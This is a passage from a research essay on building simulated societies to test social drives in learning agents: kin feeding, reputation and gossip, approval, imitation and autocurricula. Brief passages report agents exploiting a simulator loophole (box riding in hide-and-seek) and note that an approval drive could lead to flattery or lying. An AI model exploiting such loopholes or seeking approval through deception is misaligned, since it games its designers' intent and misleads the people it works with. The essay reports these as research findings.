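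With feeding allowed, they ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps for each setting. They estimated the benefit of food by comparing the lifespans of agents that did and did not receive any as infants. This probably overestimates the benefit, since infants that die early have less time to be fed. Food helped infants more in the harsher settings, and agents fed one another more in runs where the benefit was larger. The size of the benefit accounted for about 25% of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding, leaving most of it unexplained.

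A parent may feed its own child most often just because the child is usually in front of it. To allow for this, Taylor-Davies and colleagues measured

selectivity = share of feedings that went to the feeder's own offspring − share of face-to-face encounters that were with the agent's own offspring

Selectivity is the share of feedings that go to the feeder's offspring, minus the share of the agents they face that are their offspring. If those shares are 60% and 45%, selectivity is 0.15. It would be 0 if agents fed whoever stood in front of them. Selectivity and the amount of feeding both rose with the benefit of food, but selectivity followed it less closely. Runs with more feeding were also much more selective.

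Two further sets of runs tested how the agents managed this. One removed the label that identified an agent's own offspring, and the other scattered newborns at random across the map. In both sets, how much agents fed others and how selectively they did so were less closely linked to the benefit of food, especially when newborns were scattered. Parents apparently relied more on having their children nearby than on recognising them.

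However, the comparison somewhat favours nearness. A window of 121 squares covers only 1.2% of this world, so most scattered newborns begin life out of their parent's sight. Scattering the births therefore removed most opportunities for parents to recognise their young by label, as well as the nearness. A fairer test of recognition would keep families together but mix in equal numbers of other agents' infants.

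The infants were also less dependent than human ones. An active infant uses 1.1 energy a step and starves after about 59 steps without food, but an idle one loses only 10 energy before it becomes an adult. It would then need another 30 energy to reproduce. In this world, parents' help probably mattered as much for their children's reproduction as for their survival.

For someone designing a social drive, the main limitation is that these agents never learn, because each network stays fixed for life. Evolution therefore produced a habit of feeding infants rather than a drive that leads a learner to discover feeding. The simulator also identifies each parent's infants for it. Because offspring are near-copies of a single parent, altruism evolves more easily than it would with two parents. An act that lowers the actor's fitness by 3 and raises the recipient's by 5 satisfies Hamilton's rule when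 relatedness (r) is 1, but not when it is 1/2.

### Breeding a drive

To evolve a drive, the designer can let each agent learn during its life but pass on only its reward settings, such as how strongly a crying infant affects its reward. Each child starts with an untrained network and a slightly altered copy of those settings. If the child has two parents, it can take each setting from one of them at random, which brings relatedness (r) close to the human value.

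Long childhoods make evolving the drive slow. The 500,000-step runs could fit up to 5,000 generations because agents grew up in 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second. If a childhood took nearly 16 days, as in the earlier illustration, 100 generations would take over four years. A designer could evolve the drive in a world with short lives and then test it in a long childhood, though settings suited to short lives may not work there.

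Population size is less of an obstacle. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a world of 1,024 by 1,024 squares with 10,000 agents, in which useful behaviour also evolved without a reward signal.

When learners breed, they can inherit a drive that was passed down because it helped their ancestors' children survive. Such a drive may favour children or neighbours and ignore everyone else, so the designer must inspect a learner's evolved settings and test it with strangers before calling it caring.

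### Four moral types among hunter-gatherers

*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed results for the language-model hunter-gatherers mentioned earlier. Each agent's instructions assign it one of four moral types. Universal characters help everyone and never rob or fight. Reciprocal characters help those who would help them in return, and kin-focused characters help only relatives. Selfish characters have children but do nothing for them.

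A newborn has 3 of a possible 40 health points. One failed hunt takes away 4, so hunting alone can easily kill it. Gathering plants is safer, but characters compete for the plants, which take time to regrow. A parent can give the child some of its own health points. The child always inherits its parent's moral type.

Each run started with two characters of each type and lasted 80 steps. The table gives the number of runs in which at least one character of a type was alive at the end.

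| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, two rounds of talking before each hunt, visible moral types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talking | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues explain that, when food was plentiful, kin-focused characters accepted help from universal ones and spent their surplus on their children. Once a family was large enough, it could support itself. When food was scarce, others avoided the kin-focused characters. With only one round of talking, characters often couldn't get the firm promises they wanted before joining a hunt. Hiding the moral types hurt reciprocal characters, who sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one.

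The firmest result is that kin-focused characters did best when food was plentiful, since this also held with two other language models. In other settings, universal and reciprocal characters often differ by only one run. The project's own web page, *Investigating Moral Evolution via LLM-based Agent Simulation*, even lists different winners in two settings, with universal characters winning when talking is limited and kin-focused ones dominating when types are hidden.

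The study can't show where care for children comes from, because the instructions tell every character that its success depends on how common its family's genes are at the end and that it should prioritise protecting its offspring. The selfish characters receive a second instruction that contradicts this. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual behaviour follows from the instructions and claim only that the rise and fall of each type of character is emergent. A designer can use their results to choose conditions in which helping relatives has an advantage over helping everyone, but would have to repeat the test with agents that learn.

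### How people recognise their relatives

People can't see one another's genes, so a brain that favours relatives has to rely on signs that accompanied relatedness during human evolution. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) propose that the brain keeps a "kinship index", an estimate of relatedness, for each familiar person. The researchers compared people's childhood experience of their siblings with how much they helped those siblings and how strongly they objected to incest. Seeing one's mother care for the sibling as a newborn predicted these responses, as did the length of time the two lived together as children.

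The signs a child can use to recognize a sibling depend on which of them is older. A five-year-old girl can watch her mother nurse a new baby, but the baby will never see its sister's infancy, so it has to rely on growing up with her. Seeing the mother care for a newborn may also be the stronger sign. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found that an age gap of less than about three years predicted a man's aversion to incest with his sister only if he had not seen their mother caring for her as a newborn.

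Researchers can study families with step-siblings to separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that living together influenced these relationships more than genetic relatedness did. It also cites evidence that people are more generous to those whose faces resemble their own. The evidence on living together is mixed. In the small sample of *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, how long women had lived with a sister affected their reactions to incest, but how long they had lived with a brother did not.

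All of this evidence on siblings is correlational, since researchers don't assign children to families at random. Much of it also concerns incest, and a cue that makes people sexually averse to each other need not make them care for each other. Still, the distinction between genes and upbringing matters for an AI. It will share no genes with the people around it, so a drive that depended on genetic similarity would exclude them all, while one that responded to a shared upbringing might include the people it grew up with.

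### Building a family with hidden relatedness

To test whether a learner can recognise relatives as people seem to, the simulator should record the pedigree but hide it from the learner. The world then needs households where the same agents sleep and eat together for years. Births must happen where the learner can see them, and a caregiver must spend enough time with the newborn for the learner to notice. The drive needs crude detectors for these signs, as it does for faces.

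In an ordinary family, both signs accompany relatedness, so the designer has to include some unusual ones:

| Partner | Related to the learner? | Did the learner see its caregiver with the newborn? | Did they grow up together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger sibling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Older sibling | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sibling sent away soon after birth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sibling born and raised elsewhere | Yes | No | No |
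| Step-sibling who arrives at age three | No | No | Yes |
| Baby secretly swapped at birth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Child from a distant camp | No | No | No |

The experimenter can give the learner one meal and show it two equally hungry partners, a step-sibling it grew up with and a sibling raised elsewhere. The learner should feed the step-sibling if it relies on shared upbringing, or the sibling if it somehow detects relatedness.

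The swapped baby tests whether the pedigree is hidden from the learner. The learner should be unable to tell it from a true younger sibling, so across many learners, both should be treated equally well. If learners treat true siblings better, some clue is reaching them, perhaps because relatives inherit similar colours or ways of moving. A designer who wants to study resemblance can add an inherited colour on purpose and give some unrelated agents the same one.

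How long partners live together should also vary. Suppose the drive's coupling weight is 0.1 for a stranger, rises by 0.04 for each year of living together, and stops at 0.5 after ten years. If a meal brings a partner a benefit of 5 and the learner a loss of 1, the learner should begin to help after two and a half years. If every step-sibling stayed for exactly ten years, the experimenter would see help in every case and could not tell how quickly the attachment grows.

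A learner may also prefer a sibling for reasons unrelated to kinship. Because they live together, the learner has had more practice at reading the sibling's hunger, and the sibling has had more chances to share food with the learner. To control for practice, the test can include a playmate who spends as many waking hours with the learner but sleeps in another household. To control for sharing, the test should include only partners who have never fed the learner and cannot repay it.

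## Adding reputation and gossip

A neighbour who is neither a relative nor a housemate may still help the learner because it has heard that the learner helps others. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. It makes a simulated society more like a human one, but it also creates a payoff confound, because a learner with no social drive may behave well just to protect its reputation.

### Image scoring

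*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) sets out the standard model. In each round, the program picks two players at random, a donor and a recipient. The donor can give up an amount c of its own payoff to give the recipient a larger benefit b. Each player has an image score, which starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when it refuses. Each player also has a strategy, a number k, and helps only recipients whose score is at least k.

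In one simulation, 100 players went through 125 rounds per generation and then had offspring in proportion to their payoffs. With b ten times as large as c, only players with k = 0 remained after 166 generations. Players almost never met the same partner twice, so they were not repaying one another directly. When offspring occasionally adopted a random strategy, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Choosy helpers replaced defectors, players who helped everyone gradually replaced the choosy helpers, and defectors then returned to exploit them.

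Nowak and Sigmund found that this kind of cooperation requires

q > c/b

where q is the chance that a player knows its partner's score. To see why, suppose that everyone helps a partner unless they know it refused last time. Refusing saves a player c now, but with probability q it loses b when it next needs help. If c is 1 and b is 4, q must be more than a quarter. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with q in place of relatedness.

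A learner that discounts the future needs a larger q. With γ = 0.99, help worth 4 that arrives 100 steps later counts as only 1.46, so q must be more than 0.68. If the help arrives 140 steps later, it counts as less than the 1 the learner gave up to earn a good reputation, so earning one isn't worthwhile even if everyone knows about it.

### Justified refusals

Under image scoring, a donor loses a point for refusing to help a known defector, just as it would for refusing a cooperator. This is a flaw because defectors do well unless others refuse them, and a player that wants to protect its own score will help them.

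Later models solve this by having players judge an act in context. Under a first-order norm, a donor's new reputation depends only on what the donor did. Under a second-order norm, it also depends on the recipient's reputation, and under a third-order norm, on the donor's previous reputation as well. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the third-order norms that label players only "good" or "bad" and found eight, now known as the leading eight, that keep cooperation stable. Under all eight, helping a good recipient gives the donor a good reputation, refusing one gives the donor a bad reputation, and a good donor can refuse a bad recipient and keep a good reputation. The eight norms differ in other cases. Under one of them, stern judging, anyone who helps a bad recipient gets a bad reputation.

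### When opinions differ

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone always agrees about who is good. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues gave each player its own opinions and let it occasionally misread what it saw. Suppose Ann wrongly believes Bob is bad and refuses to help him. Everyone who thinks well of Bob now thinks badly of Ann, and disagrees about her with anyone who shares her opinion of Bob.

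Disagreement spreads quickly under stern judging. Suppose two observers each misread 5% of acts. They will disagree about a donor 9.5% of the time if they agree about the recipient, and 90.5% of the time if they don't. Starting from full agreement, they disagree about 9.5% of players after everyone has acted once as donor, 33% after five times and 44% after ten. The figure approaches 50%, the same as if they had formed their opinions by tossing coins. Hilbe and colleagues' simulations also ended with random reputations under stern judging.

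They then let players following each norm compete with players who always help and players who never do. Help was worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up. Bystanders saw 90% of acts and misread 5% of what they saw. Four of the eight norms, including stern judging, almost died out. Players following the most successful norm, consistent standing, made up 89% of the population on average, but cooperation rarely exceeded 65% even where that norm was common.

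The players in this model never share their opinions of one another. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that gossip could bring those opinions back into agreement, and cite an experiment in which it aligned people's behaviour even when they had all seen the same event. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, instead propose grading reputations on a scale with more than two labels.

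### Learners that miss the benefit

In these models, players copy whoever is doing well, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover the value of a good reputation for itself, and often doesn't. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained ten simple learners for 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each. A central record labelled the learners by stern judging, with very few errors. When b was 5 and c was 1, models based on copying predicted about 70% cooperation, but these learners cooperated hardly more than they did under a norm that labelled everybody bad. Even when b was 10, they reached only about 40% cooperation.

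Early in training, the learners act mostly at random, so a good label brings little benefit and refusing to help seems better. Once all the learners refuse, none gains by changing alone. Replacing two of the ten learners with fixed agents that helped only partners labeled good was enough to make the rest cooperate reliably.

Anastassacos and colleagues also tried giving agents a built-in reward for "introspection", based on how well an agent's policy would do against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, partly because some learners came to treat agents labeled "bad" as the ones who deserved help. When the agents also had to assign the labels themselves, cooperation reached only 30% with fixed agents as half the population. Adding introspection raised it to 80%.

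*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) reports a similar gap between theory and learning in populations divided into two groups. Some norms that the theory predicted would lead to fair cooperation did not do so when agents learned independently.

A designer can't assume that learners without a social drive will behave well whenever a good reputation would benefit them. If only the learners with a candidate drive cooperate, the drive may have made them care about their reputation, or it may just have helped them find a benefit that the others missed.

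### People and agents at the river

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, compared people with learning agents in Clean Up, the game with the orchard and the dirty river. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a later account of the same experiment. The 120 human participants played in groups of five. In seven two-minute rounds, each player had a distinct colour and everyone could see how much the others had recently cleaned. In seven other rounds, the other players looked alike and their records were hidden. Groups cleaned and earned more when players were identifiable, mainly by taking turns at the river rather than dividing it into territories.

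The researchers then trained 120 agents for each condition, with an extra reward for keeping up with the group:

reputation reward = −2.71 × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) − 0.18 × (excess above it)

The two weights are averages because they varied slightly between agents. These agents also cleaned more when they were identifiable, and they took turns.

The effect of anonymity is weak evidence, because the researchers simulated anonymity by adding noise to the records from which the agents calculated the reputation reward. The turn-taking is more impressive, since the reward has no term for it. The reward doesn't specifically favour cleaning either, because a group in which nobody cleans incurs no penalty. According to Hughes and colleagues, the reputation reward was small compared with the reward from apples by the end of training, and they think its main effect was to nudge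 the agents into discovering cleaning. An experimenter could check this by removing the reputation reward and letting the agents keep learning. If they kept cleaning, the apples alone would be enough to sustain it.

The human results don't show whether people cared about their standing itself or about its consequences. Players could pay 4 points to take 40 from someone else, so a visible free-rider risked losing money.

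### Gossip among language models

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had language-model agents play the donor game over many generations to see whether norms of indirect reciprocity would develop. According to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), cooperation emerged but depended on favourable starting conditions, and the study tested few models. In RepuNet, a 2025 system by Ren and colleagues, agents update numerical reputations through encounters and gossip, and use them to decide whom to stay in contact with. RepuNet relies on having some altruists from the start, much like the fixed agents that Anastassacos and colleagues added.

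*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* instead studies self-interested agents that write gossip in their own words. They can explain that someone refused a request because the requester had cheated them, which a score can't convey. *Gossip Agents* (2026) models reputation as opinions that spread through a changing network.

As in other simulations of this kind, the language models' cooperation doesn't show that a learner starting from nothing would cooperate. The models are more useful as the learner's gossiping neighbours. Before it understands sentences, the learner could receive their reports in a fixed form showing, for example, who helped or refused whom.

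Reputation can also affect whom a learner imitates. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) found that reputation increased cooperation by changing how learners took in social information, not by rewarding cooperative acts directly. A learner that copies neighbours with good reputations might therefore become helpful even if it has no drive to help and gains nothing from its own reputation.

### Choosing how reputation works

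A public score that the simulator updates is the easiest reputation system to start with. All agents agree on each other's reputations, so the leading eight norms can work. But for a drive like Approval Reward, the learner's partners must also look pleased or annoyed with it.

If agents learn about one another through gossip instead, the designer has to decide who sees each act. Suppose that 4 of a learner's 20 neighbours see it help or refuse. Then q is 0.2, which is too low for the learner to gain by helping when c is 1 and b is 4. If each witness tells one neighbour who hasn't heard, q rises to 0.4 and the learner gains by helping. It no longer gains if more than 37.5% of the witnesses' reports are false, describing help as refusal and refusal as help.

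Witnesses may also not know enough to judge what they see. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, model observers who don't know the players' reputations. These observers can't tell whether a refusal to help is justified or selfish, so the designer has to specify what they will assume.

False reports are worth adding later, since human gossip is sometimes malicious. But if there are too many, agents may start to ignore gossip. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) cites two simulation studies in which players tended to ignore information from others once it became unreliable.

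Records should last longer than the usual gap between meetings. In Hughes and colleagues' model, the record of a player's cleaning lost half its value in 23 steps. That suits a game where players are constantly in view, but in a village where neighbours meet every few thousand steps, the record would fade almost completely between meetings. If records never fade, though, a learner that behaved badly early on might never recover its reputation.

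If agents can choose their partners, a bad reputation does more harm, since the learner can lose company as well as help. Choice also lets a learner that dislikes disapproval escape it by moving to partners who disapprove less. Keeping the partners fixed at first makes the results easier to interpret.

### Approval as an innate drive

Byrnes's Approval Reward would make other people's good opinion rewarding in itself. In *Social drives 2*, he uses it to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame, want admiration and follow norms. The reward is strongest when the opinion comes from someone the person likes and considers important. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds. A test of this drive therefore needs partners who matter to the learner to different degrees and who approve of different things.

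The drive for approval doesn't determine which norms the learner will adopt. Byrnes gives honesty, ruthlessness and baggy jeans as examples of what a group might admire. The drive can lead to a desire to help, but also to flattery, lying and taking credit for other people's work. A learner with only this drive might become cruel in a group that admired cruelty.

Byrnes also thinks that imagining a friend's approval gives a faint version of the same reward, and that some people may imagine such approval 10,000 times a day. This could explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching. He compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which can still be frightening at first even if you know the spider can't get out. He claims only that the effect exists in the short term, and gives reasons why people might still break norms when they are confident of getting away with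 it.

A commenter on the essay objected that the drive can't explain how people began to punish norm-breakers, because punishing someone shows what you value only if observers already know that people punish what they dislike. Byrnes replied that people may first get angry at those who make their lives worse, and that others then learn to read anger as a sign of what someone values. If he is right, a simulation with Approval Reward but nothing like anger may never develop punishment for harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

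Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the view that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for norms and proposes a cultural explanation instead. That explanation may be compatible with Approval Reward, since this drive isn't specialised for norms. An experimenter could test how much culture can do without the drive by raising learners with and without it in the same norm-following group.

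### Caring about approval or about its benefits

When well-informed neighbours can repay a learner, it might help for at least three reasons. It may want the payoff, enjoy approval, or care about the recipient's need, as a coupled learner does. The table shows what each kind of learner should do once it understands its situation, assuming the learner gives something up by helping and the recipient can't repay it.

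| Situation | Payoff only | Approval drive | Coupling drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours watch and can repay later | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Final round, with approving neighbours watching | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| Approving friend watches but can't reward, punish or tell anyone | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| Nobody can ever find out | Refuses | May help at first | Helps |
| Powerless friend approves of refusal | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |

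The last row is useful because an approval drive and a coupling drive lead to opposite predictions there. The first row can't distinguish any of the learners.

These tests fail if the learner doesn't realise that its situation has changed. A learner that spent its whole childhood in public may go on helping in private out of habit. Its childhood should therefore include walls, darkness and time alone, as well as neighbours who move away for good. Before relying on the results, the experimenter should check that learners without a social drive stop helping in private and in final rounds.

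The powerless audience also has to matter to the learner. If a stranger watches from behind glass, a learner with an approval drive may ignore the stranger, because Approval Reward depends on the learner liking and admiring the person watching. A better choice is an old friend who is about to leave for good. The friend can see the learner and react visibly, but can't hand over anything or speak to anyone else.

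The experimenter should follow the learner over many opportunities to help unobserved. Either habit or imagined approval could make it help at first, and both might fade. If learners with the drive keep helping for much longer than learners that had the same childhood but lack the drive, that would be decent evidence for imagined approval, provided they have no coupling drive.

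## Supplying experts to copy and social tasks that grow harder

The learner's neighbours judge it, but they also have skills it doesn't have yet, such as finding water in a dry season or calming an angry partner. A designer has to decide how the learner will pick up these skills and how to keep giving it new problems once it has solved the old ones.

### Watching and being taught

Byrnes's belief that children learn mainly by watching draws on the work of David Lancy, an anthropologist who compares childhoods across cultures. Lancy argues that adults in most societies rarely teach children the skills they will need as adults, and that when they do instruct children, it is mostly to manage their behaviour. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* likewise notes that young children copy new acts even when nobody is trying to teach them. Watching can be active, since a child chooses what to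 look at, guesses what the person will do next, and practises alone later.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky put more emphasis on help from others. His "zone of proximal development" is the gap between what a child can do alone and what it can do with an adult or a more capable peer. As Nguyen explains, a teacher can help a child across this gap by drawing its attention to the part of a task that matters or by simplifying the surroundings.

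These views are partly compatible, because Lancy's evidence is about deliberate teaching, and a companion can bring a task within a child's reach without meaning to, for instance by leaving a root half dug up. An experimenter could test whether a responsive expert helps more by giving one group of learners an expert that works at its normal pace and ignores them, and another group an expert that slows down and repeats any step a learner gets wrong. If both groups do equally well after the expert leaves, recordings would be enough, and they are much easier to supply than a responsive teacher.

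*Social Learning Through Interactions With Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) found that machine-learning researchers have succeeded with copying, instruction and collaboration separately, but have done little to combine them in one embodied agent.

### An expert who comes and goes

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied copying by placing agents in hilly three-dimensional worlds with several coloured spheres. An agent earns 1 point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses 1 for a wrong one, repeating the circuit until the episode ends. The order changes every episode, and the agent has to discover it. With five spheres there are 24 possible circuits, and two are right (one order and its reverse), so a random guess succeeds one time in twelve. A scripted expert walks the correct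 route, but during training it disappears and reappears at random.

The researchers measured how much the agent learned from the expert with

transmission = (F − S)/2E + (H − S)/2E

where E is the expert's score, S is the agent's score alone, F is its score with the expert present throughout, and H is its score when the expert leaves halfway. Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that can only follow might score 20 with the expert, 10 if the expert leaves halfway and 0 alone, so its transmission is 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route scores 20, 20 and 0, which gives 1. An agent that ignores the expert gets 0, but so does one that has mastered the task and no longer needs an expert, so an experimenter should always report the solo score as well.

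In a simple world, the agents first explored without much success, then learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order by trying the spheres themselves. Agents that had never had an expert did not reach this last stage.

To find out what the agents needed, Bhoopchand and colleagues removed one component at a time, a procedure called ablation. Agents scored nothing if they lacked a memory, an expert, or an extra training task of predicting the expert's location. Without that task, they treated the expert as background noise. If the expert never vanished during training, they learned to follow it but couldn't continue alone. In complex worlds, they also needed tasks that became harder as they improved.

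The best agents remembered the route after the expert left and kept following it for several more stretches of 900 steps, although they had trained only on episodes of 1,800 steps. In 1,000 trials where the expert showed one of the two correct directions, every circuit the agent completed was in that direction. This is strong evidence that the agents got their information from the expert.

But when the expert showed a wrong route, the agents copied that too, and repeated it after the expert had gone. In training, they had met only near-perfect experts. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest including experts that make mistakes or have different aims, so that agents learn whom to copy. According to *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans*, children tend to copy an adult when a task is new and a peer when it is familiar, and they also consider the person's prestige, familiarity and group.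 A simulated village should therefore contain several experts who differ in these respects.

The experiment was still very different from a childhood. The researchers froze the networks before testing, so the agents kept each route only in short-term memory, whereas a learner that grows up must keep its skills for years.

### Learners that ignore experts

An agent can watch an expert and learn nothing from it. Suppose a novice sees an expert open a door with a key. Many reinforcement learning methods adjust an agent's policy in proportion to the reward that agent collected, so if the novice collected no reward in that episode, its policy does not change.

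Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a flat grid that inspired the task with the spheres. Ordinary learners settled for the single point that the first goal always brings, whether or not experts were present. The researchers then had the learners also predict what they would see next, which forced them to keep track of the expert's movements. Most of these learners eventually outscored the experts by waiting while an expert incurred the penalties of discovering the order, and then following it.

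They learned to do this only when mistakes carried a large penalty. With no penalty for a wrong goal, the agents explored for themselves. Learners that always trained with experts became dependent on them and stopped exploring when alone. Switching one such learner to 75% solo episodes and 25% episodes with experts kept it able to both learn from experts and explore alone. A simulated childhood should include plenty of time without an expert, and some skills for which trial and error brings large penalties.

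Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, built a survival game with 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe. Transmission was −0.056 for ordinary learners and −0.010 for learners with a prediction task like Ndousse's, and neither differs meaningfully from zero. But this was a poor test of whether the learners could copy, because learners that couldn't see the experts already averaged 15.44 achievements, while the expert averaged 15.84. Even perfect copying would have produced a transmission of only about 0.025, less than the measurement error of 0.08. Experimenters can avoid this problem by checking the gap between novice and expert before starting.

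In a separate experiment without experts, the agents used one another's crafting tables over 90% of the time. Evidently, neighbours can help a learner a lot just by leaving useful things around. To separate this benefit from copying, Ye and colleagues made the experts invisible in the comparison condition but left their tools in place.

*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) tested how simulated learners perform after an expert leaves. Some of the learners headed for wherever the expert was. After it left, those that had stored only habits did worse than similar learners that had never had an expert, while those that had also learned the layout of the world kept improving. None of the learners tried to infer what the expert wanted, so successful copying is not evidence that a learner understands other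 minds or cares about them.

Designers may not have to script every expert, because knowledge can build up over generations of agents. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, 2024) found that this happens in reinforcement learning when training balances copying with independent discovery. In *Language and Experience* (2025), each agent played a game for two lives and then wrote advice for its successor. Over ten generations, scores rose in every game that the first generation had not already mastered, though in two games they sometimes fell from one generation to a later one. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) reports that social learning stabilised farming once agents had discovered it.

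The language-model agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) built up a lasting culture only when they could reuse and extend what others had made. When they could pass on ideas only through messages, each line of ideas soon ended. A world meant to support traditions should therefore let tools and records outlast their makers.

### Challenges that agents create for one another

A learner that has copied everything its neighbours know needs harder problems, which other agents can supply by learning too. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) named the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They imagine someone playing alone on a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing more to learn. With an opponent, every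 improvement by one side creates a new problem for the other.

The best-known example is OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and -1 if the seekers could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. The hiders had the first 40% of each episode to prepare, and no agent was rewarded for touching objects.

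| New strategy | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run | From early on |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers climb in over ramps | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes first | Later still |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Box riding works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. Agents trained through an autocurriculum will find loopholes like this in a designer's social rules as well.

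The standard agents took 31.7 billion steps to reach the fourth strategy, nearly ten times the 3.3 billion waking steps of a simulated childhood. A single learner is unlikely to live through such a sequence, so a designer may have to train the neighbours in advance and introduce them in order of skill.

The hiders also divided up the work, each bringing its own box, but they shared a reward, so this isn't evidence that they cared about one another.

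### Programs that design worlds

In an autocurriculum, the agents change while the rules stay the same, whereas an environment generator is a program that changes the world. POET, from 2019, generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers by altering earlier courses, and kept only the ones that were neither too easy nor too hard. XLand, a 2021 project from DeepMind, varied the landscape, goals and other players in games that included hide-and-seek.

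PAIRED, from 2020, chose worlds by the learner's regret, which is how much better it could have done:

regret = best achievable score − learner's score

Nobody knows the best achievable score in a new world, so PAIRED estimated it from the score of a second agent. Suppose a generator proposes three villages. In the first, food grows by the door, and both agents score 10. In the second, all the food is behind a gate that nobody can open, and both score 0. In the third, neighbours trade only with those who keep appointments, and the second agent scores 8 while the learner scores 3. Regret, the gap between the two scores, is 0 in the first two villages and 5 in the third, so the generator chooses the third. A generator that only tried to lower the learner's score would choose the second village, where the learner can't learn anything.

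Regret can be a poor basis for choosing tasks in a social world. Suppose a neighbour leaves its food unguarded. The second agent steals it and scores 10, while the learner trades fairly and scores 6. The generator counts the difference of 4 as room for the learner to improve, so it supplies more trusting neighbours and the learner gets more and more practice at theft.

It also undermines comparisons. A learner with a strong social drive will pass up more chances to steal than one without, so a generator that measures regret by payoff will give the two learners different training tasks. The experimenter won't know whether a later difference in behaviour comes from the drive or the tasks.

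### Generated worlds

Neural networks can also produce interactive worlds directly. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a moving scene that a user can explore. At the time, a scene stayed consistent for a few minutes, and DeepMind listed interaction among several independent agents as an unsolved problem. Such a world could give a learner varied places to explore, but not a neighbour it would know for years. It also has no separate record of what is true in it, so although a generated child may look hungry, the experimenter has no energy level to check.

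*AgentGarten* (2026) describes a design better suited to social experiments. An ordinary program keeps track of the world and enforces its rules, and a neural network only draws what the agents see. A partner's hunger could be an exact number that lasts as long as the program runs, and mistakes in the drawing can't corrupt it. An experimenter could also replay the same events with a different appearance to test whether a drive's detectors depend on how a partner looks. The network may draw faces poorly, because it works from rough shapes and takes colours from a reference picture and a written description, so the learner might never see a blush or a slight smile.

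Agents in *AgentGarten* began using ramps and building shelters in hide-and-seek after a handful of games. Their pretraining had already taught them what ramps are for, and may have included accounts of the OpenAI experiment, so their progress is not comparable with learning from nothing. They also improve by writing playbooks for their successors, which preserves knowledge but not the individual agents, so a designer would still have to add lasting partners.

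### Signs of a bad curriculum

Social tasks can seem to grow harder when the agents are only cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each strategy beating the last and losing to an older one. Saving a copy of every partner once a simulated month makes this easy to detect. If the learner copes well with this month's partners but badly with those from a year ago, it is probably cycling. Keeping some of the old copies in the village helps the learner remember how to deal with them.

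Reward is a poor measure of progress in these worlds. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, because small teams often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues learned more by counting how often agents moved and locked objects. They also tested hide-and-seek agents on new tasks such as navigation and construction, where the agents had a modest advantage over untrained ones in several cases.

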